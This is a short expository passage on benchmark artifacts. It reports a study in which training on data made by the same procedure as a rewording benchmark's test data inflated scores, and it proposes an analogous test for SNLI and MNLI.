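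A benchmark can also reward a model for training on data made by the same procedure as its own test data. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, studied a benchmark where a model has to find a reworded version of a mathematics problem. A language model had written the reworded versions from a fixed prompt. Habibullah and colleagues trained two copies of a search model on 6,145 examples each. A different language model wrote the first copy's examples from the benchmark's prompt. The second copy's examples were made without a language model, and a computer algebra program checked that the problems were equivalent.

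On the benchmark's easy level, the copy trained on the matching procedure led by 45 points. On real duplicates, which were olympiad problems printed in two languages, it led by less than 10 points, and both copies did worse than the model had before this training. Training on rewordings from two unrelated prompts recovered 30 and 22 of the 45 points, so the exact prompt explained only part of the lead, and much of it came from the general style of machine-written text.

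In SNLI and MNLI, too, different people followed the same procedure, writing each hypothesis to fit a given label. A similar experiment could compare a model trained on MNLI with one trained on an equally large corpus that has the same label definitions but whose hypotheses were not written to fit a label. If the MNLI-trained model outperformed the other by much more on SNLI than on naturally occurring sentence pairs, some of its success on SNLI would probably come from the shared way of writing hypotheses.
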